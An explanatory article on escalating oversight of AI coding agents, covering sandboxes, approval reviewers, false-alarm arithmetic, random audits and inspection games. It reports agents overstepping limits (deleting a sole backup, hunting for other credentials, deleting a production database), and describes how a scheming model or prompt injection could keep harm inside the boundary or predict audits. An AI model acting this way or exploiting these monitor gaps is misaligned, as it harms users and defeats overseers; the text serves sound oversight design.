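# Monitoring That Intensifies When an AI Agent Leaves Its Permitted Bounds

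## How monitoring with a boundary and a trigger works

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps. Many systems monitor an agent lightly while it stays within limits its operator set in advance, and closely once it tries to go beyond them, for example by opening a new website or another folder, or seeking a wider permission. The best-documented examples are coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's machine.

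Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the project's files, changes two of them and runs the test again. Each of these steps is a tool call, an action the agent asks its software to carry out, and nobody checks them one by one. Then the agent tries to fetch a software library from a server the project has never used. The connection fails, so the agent asks for network access. A reviewer, either a person or a second model, looks at the request before anything leaves the machine.

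OpenAI runs its coding agent, Codex, in roughly this way. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network policy that lets Codex contact expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

An agent's envelope is the set of files, commands and destinations it may use under light monitoring. A crossing is any action outside the envelope, whether attempted or completed. The trigger is the rule or measurement that detects the crossing, in this case a check of the server's name against a list. Escalation is the move to closer oversight that follows. When the agent asks for network access, it makes an access request. Operators can define the envelope in many ways, but the sequence of crossing, trigger and escalation stays the same.

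The reviewer may allow the call and let the agent continue, or deny it and give a reason. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a Codex feature in which a second model does the reviewing. After a denial, the agent is told to look for a materially safer route and not to reach the same result by a workaround. If no safer route exists, it should stop and ask the user. A third possible outcome is that the run stops. Codex ends its current turn after three denials in a row. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent Claude Code, when in "auto mode", returns to the user after three consecutive denials or twenty in total, and shuts down if there is no user to ask.

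OpenAI uses a separate reviewer rather than letting the agent judge its own requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that training has shaped the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

The design also exists outside commercial coding tools. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that run scientific computing jobs. They can edit freely in the user's workflow and data folders but need approval for every write elsewhere in the user's home folder, partly because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings. Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 deployed agent systems in April 2026 for *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026). They found that 16 let users configure boundaries and 15 asked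 for approval while the agent worked.

### Three alternatives

A developer could instead review every action before the agent takes it. Claude Code's manual mode, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, comes close to this by asking before every action except reading. Someone who studies each request gets good protection, and Anthropic concedes that replacing such a person with its automated reviewer is arguably a step back. But few people stay that careful. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, but Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while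 the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

That decline is approval fatigue. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have cared less than an owner would, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. But low stakes alone do not explain the decline within sessions. It fits older research on computer warnings, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to a warning each time it reappears.

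Even attentive users can make bad decisions, because a request may not contain the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent's actions through automatically. In 31, users approved a request that showed a command but not its effects on their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Because the reports cover only failures, they cannot show how often users prevented damage by refusing a request.

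If everything were monitored equally, a second model would check every tool call, even when the agent stayed within its permitted bounds. This can catch harm the agent does without crossing a boundary, but it uses more computing and adds delay. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a monitor that reasoned step by step about each action used 4 to 8 times as much computing as the agent's own turn when the agent was a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every word. The ratio was 41 to 64 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. One check took about 33 seconds, while the agents' own turns took between 6 and 30.

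Those figures are for a thorough monitor. The same study tested a readout of the agent's internal activity that adds only about a hundred-millionth to the agent's computing, though it requires access to the model's internals. Watching everything can therefore take little computing, and escalation exists to limit the much larger amount needed when a capable model reasons about what the agent does. *AgentSoV* (2026), a study of monitoring in groups of agents, warns that a system that escalates only on a sign of suspicion may overlook failures that look harmless where they occur but do damage downstream.

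The third alternative is a sandbox with no exceptions. A sandbox is a computing environment that technically limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. Anthropic sealed the first version of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, inside a simulated computer where no component had the authority to grant an exception. The reason, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, is that an office worker should not have to judge technical commands. A sealed sandbox limits the agent regardless of the agent's motives, and nobody has to watch it. It also prevents the theft of passwords from inside the sandbox, provided they are never put there.

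Sealing an agent off makes it less useful. Someone has to configure each new capability, and in the opening case the agent would never get its library. The isolation around Cowork also kept companies' security software from monitoring activity inside it. Isolation doesn't protect what is inside the boundary either. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with write access to a project folder can still alter the code there.

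A boundary with a trigger lets the agent act inside a sandbox without asking permission and request access to anything outside it. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%. The drop is large because most of a coding agent's work is local, but this also means that most of its work isn't closely reviewed.

### Prevention and escalation

The edge of the sandbox is often also the point where the trigger fires, but the two have different functions. OpenAI's *Sandbox* treats them as separate controls. The sandbox sets the technical limits, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before exceeding them. Prevention makes an action impossible, while escalation allows it if a reviewer agrees. In the opening case, the sandbox first blocks the connection. The reviewer can then lift the block for that request, after which the sandbox no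 longer protects against that action.

A trigger can also work without a sandbox. Claude Code's auto mode does not require one, and when there is none, the protection depends on the reviewing model's judgement.

In a February 2026 exercise inside Anthropic, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that resembled routine work. The agent sent out confidential data in 24 of 25 runs. Checks that judge whether an agent's actions match the user's wishes could not catch this, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment work in such a case. But a block on unknown servers stops the download of a needed library as well as a theft of data, whereas a reviewer can consider what the user asked for. Operators therefore tend to block actions an agent should never need and escalate those it might need.

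### Before the action or after it

Human oversight happens before, during and after an agent's work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large company. The developers set controls beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results.

The reviewer in the opening case decides before the action, the last point at which irreversible harm can be prevented. The agent has to wait, and the reviewer has to predict what the action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that replaces some of this prediction with observation. It runs each command in a copy of the workspace, reports the effects to the approver, and then either keeps the changes or rolls them back with a reason. On a test set that hides harmful behaviour inside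 the tools a command calls, 7.8% of cases ended in harm with this system, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Rolling back can undo damage to files but can't retrieve data sent to a stranger's server, so a trial of the opening request would be safe only with the network cut off.

*Cadence* (2026) describes monitors that read the record of a run at fixed intervals while the agent keeps working. This reduces delay, but a serious failure may be impossible to repair by the time the inspection ends.

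Log review happens later still. When security software at OpenAI raises an alert about Codex, a triage model reads the original request, the tool calls, the approvals and the results, and the security team uses its analysis to separate expected behaviour and benign mistakes from real problems. This is also escalation after a trigger, but it draws on fuller evidence and comes too late to prevent the action. Even then, Anthropic points out that once hidden instructions have steered an agent into sending data out, the log may show only a successful, authorised call.

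### Four sources of harm

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and they differ in how likely they are to trip a trigger.

An overeager action serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy up a folder that held some rubbish and a backup file with the only copy of a set of working passwords. Three of the four deleted the backup. The file was inside the project folder, so a boundary drawn around that folder would have allowed the deletion. Across about 7,500 runs of 500 such scenarios, the share of runs with an overeager action ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the agent software and the model. Every scenario was built around a temptation, so these are not rates for ordinary work.

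Honest mistakes come from a wrong belief about the surroundings. The agent may mistake a shared database for a test copy, or another person's job for its own. Only some of these mistakes lead across a boundary, since the agent has no reason to prefer mistakes that cross one over mistakes that don't.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, to redirect the agent. The programmer Simon Willison worries about it more than about accidental damage. An attacker who wants data usually has to get it out of the machine, which is a reason to put the trigger on network access. But such a trigger may not catch every theft. An outside party reported to Anthropic that hidden instructions could make Claude Cowork send a user's files to an attacker through a service on its list of permitted destinations, even with the sandbox working as its designers intended.

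The last source is a model pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. Such a model is the hardest case for the design because it could choose its actions with the boundary in mind. Trębacz and colleagues say nobody should rely on OpenAI's automated reviewer against it, because a model that hides its intent may write an innocent-looking access request or act within the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

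### Counting what a monitor catches

Two measures, recall and the false-positive rate, recur in the evidence. Recall is the share of harmful actions that a monitor catches, and the miss rate is the share it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags or blocks. Both measures depend on which actions one counts, as an invented example of 1,000 actions shows.

| What happens to the action | Harmful (10) | Harmless (990) |
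|---|---|---|
| Stays in the envelope, without close review | 4 | 936 |
| Crosses, and the reviewer allows it | 1 | 53 |
| Crosses, and the reviewer denies it | 5 | 1 |

The reviewer catches five of the six harmful actions that reach it, a recall of 83%. The system as a whole catches five of the ten harmful actions, or 50%. The trigger also flags 54 of the 990 harmless actions, a false-positive rate of 5.5%, and the reviewer has to check each one. It wrongly denies one of those 54 (1.9%), which is about 0.1% of all harmless actions.

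Even a perfect reviewer would raise the recall of the whole system only to 60%, because it never sees four of the ten harmful actions. OpenAI lists this among the limits of its own reviewer: "It only evaluates actions that ask to cross a boundary." The example assumed that six in ten harmful actions would ask to cross one. The design's value depends on this share, which for real agents has to come from evidence.

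## What calculation shows about cost and missed harm

The share of harmful actions that cross the boundary, written s, limits what the whole system can catch. Let r_out be the reviewer's recall on harmful actions outside the envelope, and r_in the recall of whatever checks apply inside it. Every harmful action falls on one side or the other, so overall recall is an average of the two, weighted by how much of the harm lies on each side:

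overall recall = s × r_out + (1 − s) × r_in

With no checks inside the envelope, r_in is zero and overall recall is at most s.

In an invented example, an agent carries out 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The boundary is crossed by 700 actions, including 8 of the harmful ones, so s is 80%. The reviewer has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and actions inside the envelope get no close review. Alternatively, the operator could send all 10,000 actions to the same reviewer.

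| | Review crossings only | Review everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 700 | 10,000 |
| Harmful actions caught, on average | 7.2 | 9 |
| False alarms, on average | about 7 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 51% | 8% |

The boundary cuts reviews by 93% and makes each alarm far more likely to be correct, but overall recall falls from 90% to 72%. Redrawing the boundary so that nine of the ten harmful actions cross it would raise recall to 81% with the same reviewer, though a tighter boundary would probably also send more harmless actions to review.

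The comparison assumes that the reviewer is as accurate on the ten-thousandth action as on the first, which is doubtful for a person because of approval fatigue. If reviewing every action lowered the reviewer's recall below 72%, reviewing only the crossings would catch more harm with fewer reviews.

### What the boundary saves

The trigger has to check every action, and the reviewer has to examine only the crossings. If q is the share of all actions that cross, then:

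cost per action = cost of the trigger's check + q × cost of a review

In the example, q is 7%, so if a check costs a hundredth as much as a review, the system costs 8% as much as reviewing everything. Checking a server's name against a list costs almost nothing, but using a model as the trigger can use up much of the saving.

Harmless actions account for 692 of the 700 crossings, so the cost of monitoring depends almost entirely on ordinary work. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, found the same pattern in computer-generated records of coding agents. In their system, 847 pattern-matching rules checked every step at no cost, and a language model judged the steps on which the rules were uncertain. Uncertainty, rather than a boundary crossing, triggered the closer check, but the cost formula is the same. The rules sent 25.8% of steps to the model, which lowered the cost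 of a thousand steps from 30 cents to about 8. When the researchers varied the share of rogue runs from 1% to 20%, the share of steps sent to the model changed only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

### Why rare harm produces mostly false alarms

In the example, harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. If a reviewer with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate reviews every action, eleven of every twelve alarms are false, because the few errors on harmless actions still outnumber the harmful actions caught. People tend to overlook this imbalance when they judge an alarm by the quality of the detector alone, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

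Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the point to software that watches computers for break-ins. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are true from the base rate p, the recall r and the false-positive rate f:

share of alarms that are true = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Axelsson imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them harmful. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the site gets about one false alarm a day, and if the detector also catches both intrusions, two-thirds of its alarms are true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it gets a hundred false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are true. Recall, the share of intrusions caught, affects the share of true alarms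 much less. Lowering recall from 100% to 70% at the 1 in 100,000 rate reduces that share only from 66% to 58%.

How many false alarms a person will tolerate is a separate matter. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would lose faith in a device whose alarms were wrong half the time. Axelsson also assumed the numbers of intrusions and records, and modelled only one kind of intrusion. Even with other numbers in the formula, the false-positive rate will dominate the result as long as harm is rare.

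A good trigger eases the problem by raising the base rate of harm among the actions reviewed. In the invented example, 1 in 1,000 of all actions is harmful, compared with 8 in 700, or about 1 in 88, of those that cross the boundary. As a result, the share of the same reviewer's alarms that are true rises from 8% to 51%. This improvement occurs because 80% of harmful actions cross the boundary, compared with 7% of harmless ones. If 7% of both crossed, the boundary would do no better than picking actions at random. It would still save 93% of the reviews, but only 8% of alarms would be true, and the reviewer would catch an average of 0.63 of the ten harmful actions.

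The example also assumes that the reviewer has the same false-positive rate on crossings as on everything else, but its rate on crossings is probably higher. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested software that reads the record of an agent's finished session for signs of prompt injection. One detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of a harder set of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one on the study's mix of sessions. The share of true alerts would range from 3.9% to 11.7% depending only on which harmless sessions it read. Crossings are likely to contain the harder kind, since a harmless action that tries to contact an unfamiliar server looks more like theft than one that edits a project file. If the reviewer in the example had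 a false-positive rate of 3% on crossings, it would raise about 21 false alarms, and only 26% of its alarms would be true.

### Two filters in series

The system denies an action only if the trigger flags it and the reviewer then objects. If the two make errors independently, their rates multiply. The trigger flags 6.9% of harmless actions and the reviewer objects to 1% of those, so the system denies 0.07% of harmless actions. Recall also multiplies, so recalls of 80% and 90% combine to 72%. The reviewer cannot catch harmful actions that the trigger missed. Adding a third check that must also object would lower both the false-denial rate and recall further.

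Independence is a strong assumption. The recall formula does not need it if the operator measures r_out on crossings, but an operator who takes the reviewer's recall from a general test is assuming it. Suppose the reviewer would recognise 9 of the 10 harmful actions if it saw them all. It catches all 8 that cross if the one it would miss stays inside the envelope, and 7 if that one is among the crossings. The range for false alarms is much wider. If a reviewer would wrongly flag 100 harmless actions out of the full 10,000, the crossings might include none of those 100 or all of them, and if they include all of them, the trigger removes no false alarms.

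The benefit also depends on the first filter being unable to judge an action harmful by itself. In the system that Felicia and colleagues tested, the pattern-matching rules decided cases either way when their confidence was high, and the language model saw only the rest. On 216 test runs, the combination had a recall of 75.9%, compared with 95.4% for the language model alone. Its false-positive rate was 44.4%, compared with 5.6%, because the rules confidently flagged harmless code as harmful. A trigger that can only pass an action or refer it to a reviewer would have lost recall in the same way, but without adding false alarms of its own.

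### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing an action is worthwhile, on average, when:

probability of harm × loss if it happens × reviewer's recall > cost of the review

The cost on the right includes the computing or the person's time, the delay to the agent, and the expected cost of a false alarm. In the invented example, a crossing has a 1.14% chance of being harmful, so with 90% recall a review is worthwhile if the loss exceeds about 97 times the cost of a review. Inside the envelope, the chance is 2 in 9,300, so the loss must exceed about 5,200 times the cost. Reviewing only the crossings is therefore the best of the three simple policies when the loss is between those values. If the loss is smaller, no review is worth its cost, and if it is larger, reviewing everything is best.

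The right level of monitoring depends heavily on the price of a review. If a person's review costs $5 in total, intensifying monitoring at the boundary is the right choice for losses between about $490 and $26,000. If a model can do the same review for 5 cents, the range is about $5 to $260, and any larger loss justifies reviewing every action. Cheaper reviews therefore weaken the economic case for watching an agent lightly, and avoiding delay may become the main reason to do it.

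These are averages over many kinds of action, and the rule works better when the operator applies it to each kind separately. Deleting the only copy of a file can do far more harm than reading it, even when both actions are within the agent's permitted bounds.

A review also adds nothing when the reviewer would do no better than the first check. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) studies a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and can refer an input to a larger model. Earlier systems referred the inputs on which the classifier was least certain, but the larger model may be wrong on those too, and the classifier may be confidently wrong on others. The new method trains a second small classifier to predict how much the larger model would improve the verdict. When at most 35% of inputs could be referred, this raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points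 over the older method. The test sets contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes texts, so the gain might be different where harm is rare. The method can guarantee that referrals stay within a set limit, but only if future inputs resemble the ones used for calibration, and an attacker has good reason to make them differ.

After a reviewer raises an alarm, the operator must still decide whether to act on it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) calculates a break-even point for monitors that interrupt a model's reasoning when a step looks wrong. For one small model, interruptions spoiled sound reasoning so often that at least 56% to 59% of the monitor's flags had to be right for the interruptions to help. In another case, a monitor could be wrong more than 70% of the time and still help. Likewise, an operator can tolerate many false alarms if a wrongly denied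 agent can easily find another safe route.

An operator might also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive when intruders are rare, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. Waiting is better suited to reviewing logs than to approving irreversible actions.

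### Random audits inside the envelope

A random audit raises r_in by sending a sample of the actions inside the envelope to the reviewer. At a 2% sampling rate, the reviewer examines 186 more actions. The chance of catching any one harmful action inside the envelope is 2% × 90%, or 1.8%, so overall recall rises only from 72% to 72.4%.

Audits are much better at catching harm that repeats. If an agent takes 50 harmful actions inside the envelope, an audit that samples 2% of actions has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98^50). The reviewer must also recognise the harm, which lowers the chance of a catch to about 60% if its errors are independent. If the 50 actions are all alike, the reviewer may recognise every one or none, and the chance is closer to 57%. A single disastrous action still has a 98% chance of not being sampled. An audit that takes place after the action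 can only discover the harm, though it may stop the next case.

The other use of audits is to estimate s, which the example assumed. An operator who learns of harm only when the trigger fires will see only harm that crossed the boundary, and will conclude that s is 100%. Random audits can correct that error because they do not depend on the trigger, but they correct it slowly. If two in every 10,000 actions are harmful and inside the envelope, a 2% audit would sample one of them about once every 250,000 actions. Finding no harm in 186 audited actions is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a harm rate of 1.6%, or about 150 harmful actions among the 9,300.

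Better data on known harm would also leave wide uncertainty. If an operator had found ten harmful actions without relying on the trigger, and eight of them had crossed the permitted bounds, the 95% interval for s would run from about 44% to 97%. With a reviewer that catches 90% of the harmful actions it checks, overall recall could then be from 40% to 88%.

### An agent that knows where the boundary lies

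The calculations so far treat s as a fixed property of the agent's work. If an agent, or an attacker steering it, deliberately keeps the harm inside the boundary, s falls towards zero and overall recall towards r_in. Past incidents provide little information about such an agent, because its behaviour depends on the monitoring.

Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to deter or detect violations by someone with a reason to commit them. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the field to arms-control problems in the 1960s and survey later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

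The simplest case in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) concerns train tickets. An honest passenger pays the fare, while a fare-dodger pays, on average, the fine multiplied by the chance of inspection. These amounts are equal when the chance of inspection is the fare divided by the fine. With an invented fare of €3 and fine of €60, checking one passenger in twenty removes the advantage of cheating. Avenhaus reports that the real figures in Munich roughly fitted this rule, yet the city's treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. One likely reason was that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. Random audits of an agent would fail in the same way if the agent could tell which actions the reviewer would examine.

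Inspectors also miss some violations. Avenhaus shows that, even then, a violator gains nothing if the chance of detection exceeds gain ÷ (gain + penalty). A 2% audit by a reviewer with 90% recall has a 1.8% chance of detecting a single violation, so it deters only if the penalty is at least 55 times the gain. An operator who cannot impose such a penalty has to audit more.

Audits can be more frequent for some targets than for others. *Audit Games* (2013) models a defender who assigns each target its own probability of an audit, and an attacker who then picks the best target for themselves. In the arms-control work that Avenhaus draws on, inspectors should put more effort where a violation would be more profitable. For an agent, that suggests auditing actions that touch passwords or backups far more often than edits to a draft. The best policy usually still leaves some violations undeterred.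 *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows that when the operator must use one audit rate for everyone, complete deterrence is the best aim only as the cost of an audit approaches zero, because deterring the parties with the least to lose from being caught costs too much.

Hiding which items will be checked matters more than hiding how many. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a safety figure in twelve rounds and overstates it when it can. When the company knew which rounds the auditor would check, it reported honestly in those and overstated the figure in the rest, and no audit policy caught it. Under one policy, the auditor would check every later round after finding a suspicious gap, but it found none and so never escalated. When the auditor announced that it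 would check four random rounds but not which ones, it caught the overstatement in all 30 simulated runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. The researchers scripted the company's behaviour, so the simulation demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how real companies or agents behave. Its audit rate, one round in three, was also far above 2%.

An agent may also be able to exploit an audit budget that can run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) considers an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and faces someone who can count the visits. Suppose there is one inspection for three periods, and the penalty for being caught equals the reward for getting away with it. The inspector should then inspect with probability 1/4 in the first period. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1/3 in the second period and to 1 in the third, so that cheating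 now is never better than waiting. Committing to this schedule deters violations while an inspection remains, but nothing deters them after the last one. An operator can avoid this problem by deciding each audit with a separate random draw at a constant rate, with no fixed total.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the inspection game to two AI models, one that solves problems and one that audits the answers. The balancing audit rate is the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the gap between its reward and its penalty, the same form as in the ticket case. But the auditor also responds to incentives. Once a heavy penalty has made misbehaviour rare, an auditor rewarded for catches has little reason to look, and misbehaviour becomes attractive again. The two models therefore do not settle at a stable rate, which is a reason for an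 operator to fix the audit rate in advance and not let it fall after a quiet period.

In that study a penalty is a training signal that makes the behaviour less likely in future. A deployed agent whose parameters no longer change cannot be penalised in this way. Its operator can stop the run, withdraw permissions or retrain the model, but whether the prospect of this changes the agent's behaviour depends on the model. If it doesn't, an audit can detect harm but will not deter it. The theory is least developed for cases where reviewers make mistakes. Avenhaus treats missed violations and false alarms in small games, but *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which derives audit policies for large populations, leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

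## How the boundary is drawn

How much harmful behavior falls outside an agent's permitted bounds depends on how the operator defines them. Six kinds of definition are in use or under study, and the same action can be within bounds under one and outside them under another.

Suppose a coding agent has fixed a failing test at a company that keeps its code on GitHub, a site that hosts code for many organisations. To share the fix, the agent runs a push, a command that copies saved changes to a repository, which is a shared store of code and its history. The command looks almost identical wherever the agent sends the code, but the effect depends on the destination. Pushing to a branch for this task is routine, and a colleague will review the fix there. Pushing directly to the main branch, from which the company builds its product, skips that review. Pushing to an outsider's repository leaks the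 company's code.

The table shows what would happen to each push if the operator used only one definition.

| Definition of the envelope | Push to the task branch | Push to main | Push to an outsider's repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of network addresses that includes GitHub | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Credential for the company's repository only | Allowed | Allowed, unless the server protects main | Refused |
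| List of trusted organisations | Allowed | Allowed | Reviewed |
| Kinds of effect | Allowed | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| User's request ("fix the test and put it up for review") | Allowed | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| Learned baseline | Reviewed the first time | Reviewed the first time | Reviewed the first time |

### Six definitions and their errors

The simplest boundary is a list of folders and network addresses that the operating system enforces. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the defaults for shell commands in Claude Code's sandbox, which also apply to any program a command starts. Commands can write only inside the current project folder, and contacting a new domain prompts the user. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes stricter defaults for Codex, with no network access and read-only protection for the folder that holds the project's history. Codex would therefore need approval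 to save the fix to that history, even before pushing it.

A list of allowed domains cannot distinguish the company's repository from an outsider's on the same site. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's can let data leak, and its network filter does not inspect the contents of encrypted connections. The list matters more because sandboxed commands can, by default, read almost every file on the computer.

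Credentials set a boundary at the server. If the agent's access key covers only the company's repository, the server refuses a push anywhere else. The refusal prevents a leak, but it leads to closer oversight only if someone has connected the server's log to the monitoring. The likely mistake is giving the agent a key that covers more than the task, or leaving a second key within its reach. Codex's cloud version reduces this risk by removing secrets after set-up, before the agent starts work. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, searched the machine's settings for other keys, which might have belonged to different work.

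A list of trusted organisations and services can distinguish between two repositories on the same site. Claude Code's auto mode trusts only the current repository by default, and the operator can add the company's other repositories, storage and internal services. Such a list is likely to err by treating everything inside the organisation as safe. In another incident that Anthropic logged, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. The token never left the company, but the agent had exposed it to a system that didn't need it.

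An operator can instead name the effects that need review, such as irreversible loss, publication of internal data or weaker security. Auto mode has more than twenty rules of this kind. One covers pushing directly to main, while an explicit exception allows a push to the working branch. The reviewer has to work out the effect from the command, and adding one option turns an ordinary push into a "force push", which can overwrite the repository's history. Codex relies partly on labels. It always asks for approval when an external tool's description marks an action as destructive, so a missing or wrong label could let a harmful action through.

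Auto mode also infers limits from the user's request. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. Even the push to an outsider's repository is acceptable if the user asked to publish the code there. But requests are often vague, and Wang and colleagues argue that better models cannot remove all the ambiguity because the prompt may lack the deciding facts. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

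A learned baseline is a record of normal behaviour. The trigger fires when the agent departs from it, for example by using a resource for the first time, so nobody has to list permitted destinations in advance. AgentGuardian, a research system in the survey by Wang and colleagues, learns its baseline from an agent's earlier behaviour. The likely error is mistaking unfamiliar behaviour for harmful behaviour. On a new project, all three pushes would be unusual. If harmful pushes went unnoticed while the system was learning, later ones would look normal.

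### What products and researchers use

The April 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues covered 59 research papers and 26 security add-ons as well as the 21 products. It found that companies and researchers concentrate on different mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Products (of 21) | Papers (of 59) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries that users configure | 16 | 4 |
| Approval while the agent works | 15 | 5 |
| Written policies | 14 | 13 |
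| Labels for trusted and untrusted data | 0 | 8 |
| Checks against the user's intent | 0 | 5 |

Products differ in when they ask for approval. Claude Code in its default mode and Google's Gemini CLI in its restricted mode ask before most actions. Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and sandboxed Claude Code ask when an action would leave the sandbox. Claude Code also has a list of dangerous command patterns. All four add-ons with an approval step use either similar lists or rules the user writes. Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an agent escalate when its confidence is low.

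Researchers have tried other triggers. IsolateGPT prompts the user when one app tries to reach another. RTBAS estimates the risk of each action and prompts the user only when the risk is high. In its developers' experiments, it prevented every targeted attack with a 2% loss of usefulness.

The survey's count of zero for intent checks needs qualifying, because Anthropic had described auto mode in March 2026, and its reviewer compares actions with what the user authorised. The survey is also inconsistent about risk-based approval. It reports that no product has adopted the approach, but lists the coding tool Cursor among systems that ask for approval when estimated risk is high. The survey relied on public documents, and one researcher classified 80% of the sample, with spot checks by a second, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single zero.

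Most mature products combine several mechanisms, which makes sense because definitions of the boundary treat a code push so differently. A simple address list can exclude most of the internet. A credential or a list of trusted organisations can then separate accounts on a permitted site, and a rule about effects can identify a push to the main branch.

### Who sets the boundary, and how wide

The company that makes an agent sets the defaults, which users and their employers can change. In Codex, an employer's managed settings take precedence over a user's policy for the automated reviewer. Claude Code instead combines the lists of writable folders from every level of settings, so a user can add folders to those an administrator has allowed. But administrators can restrict network domains and readable folders to their own lists.

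Wang and colleagues found that who writes a rule largely determines how firmly a product enforces it. End users mostly write instructions in ordinary language, which the agent itself interprets. Developers and administrators write configuration files or code that a separate program can apply. Having a model write the rules would help users who can't program, but the survey cites a test of one such system, AgentSpec, in which the model produced only 71% of the necessary rules. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes fixed rules for clearly forbidden actions and a model's judgement for ambiguous ones. The paper illustrates the idea with an email agent but does not evaluate it.

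If the boundary is too narrow, harmless work keeps crossing it. According to the survey, one request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of approval prompts in Claude Code. So many prompts cause approval fatigue and encourage people to remove the limits altogether. Anthropic reports that many users of manual approval had created blanket rules, such as one allowing every shell command. Auto mode drops these rules when it starts, because they would let the most damaging commands bypass the reviewer. It keeps narrow exceptions, such as permission to run a code formatter.

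If the boundary is too wide, an agent can cause harm without crossing it. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database, which held the live data for a running service. Wang and colleagues trace this to a sandbox setting that gave the agent write access to production systems during development work. They also report that every public incident in their collection involved a product that allowed everything by default. However, they did not adjust for how many people used each product, so this does not show how often products with open or closed defaults fail.

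How wide the boundary should be also depends on the resource. An operator could let the agent edit project files freely but require approval for every new network destination. Anthropic advises limiting both file and network access, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out sensitive files, and one with unrestricted file access could alter the system to gain network access.

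### Stated and enforced limits

A user can write "never push outside the company" in the agent's instructions, or give the agent a key that works only for the company's repository. The instruction is easier to write, but it works only if the agent complies. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 14 policy layers they counted in products depend on the agent's compliance, including the instruction files that Claude Code and Cursor read at the start of a session. A prompt injection that contradicts the instruction can defeat it, because the model applying the rule is the same one the injection might mislead.

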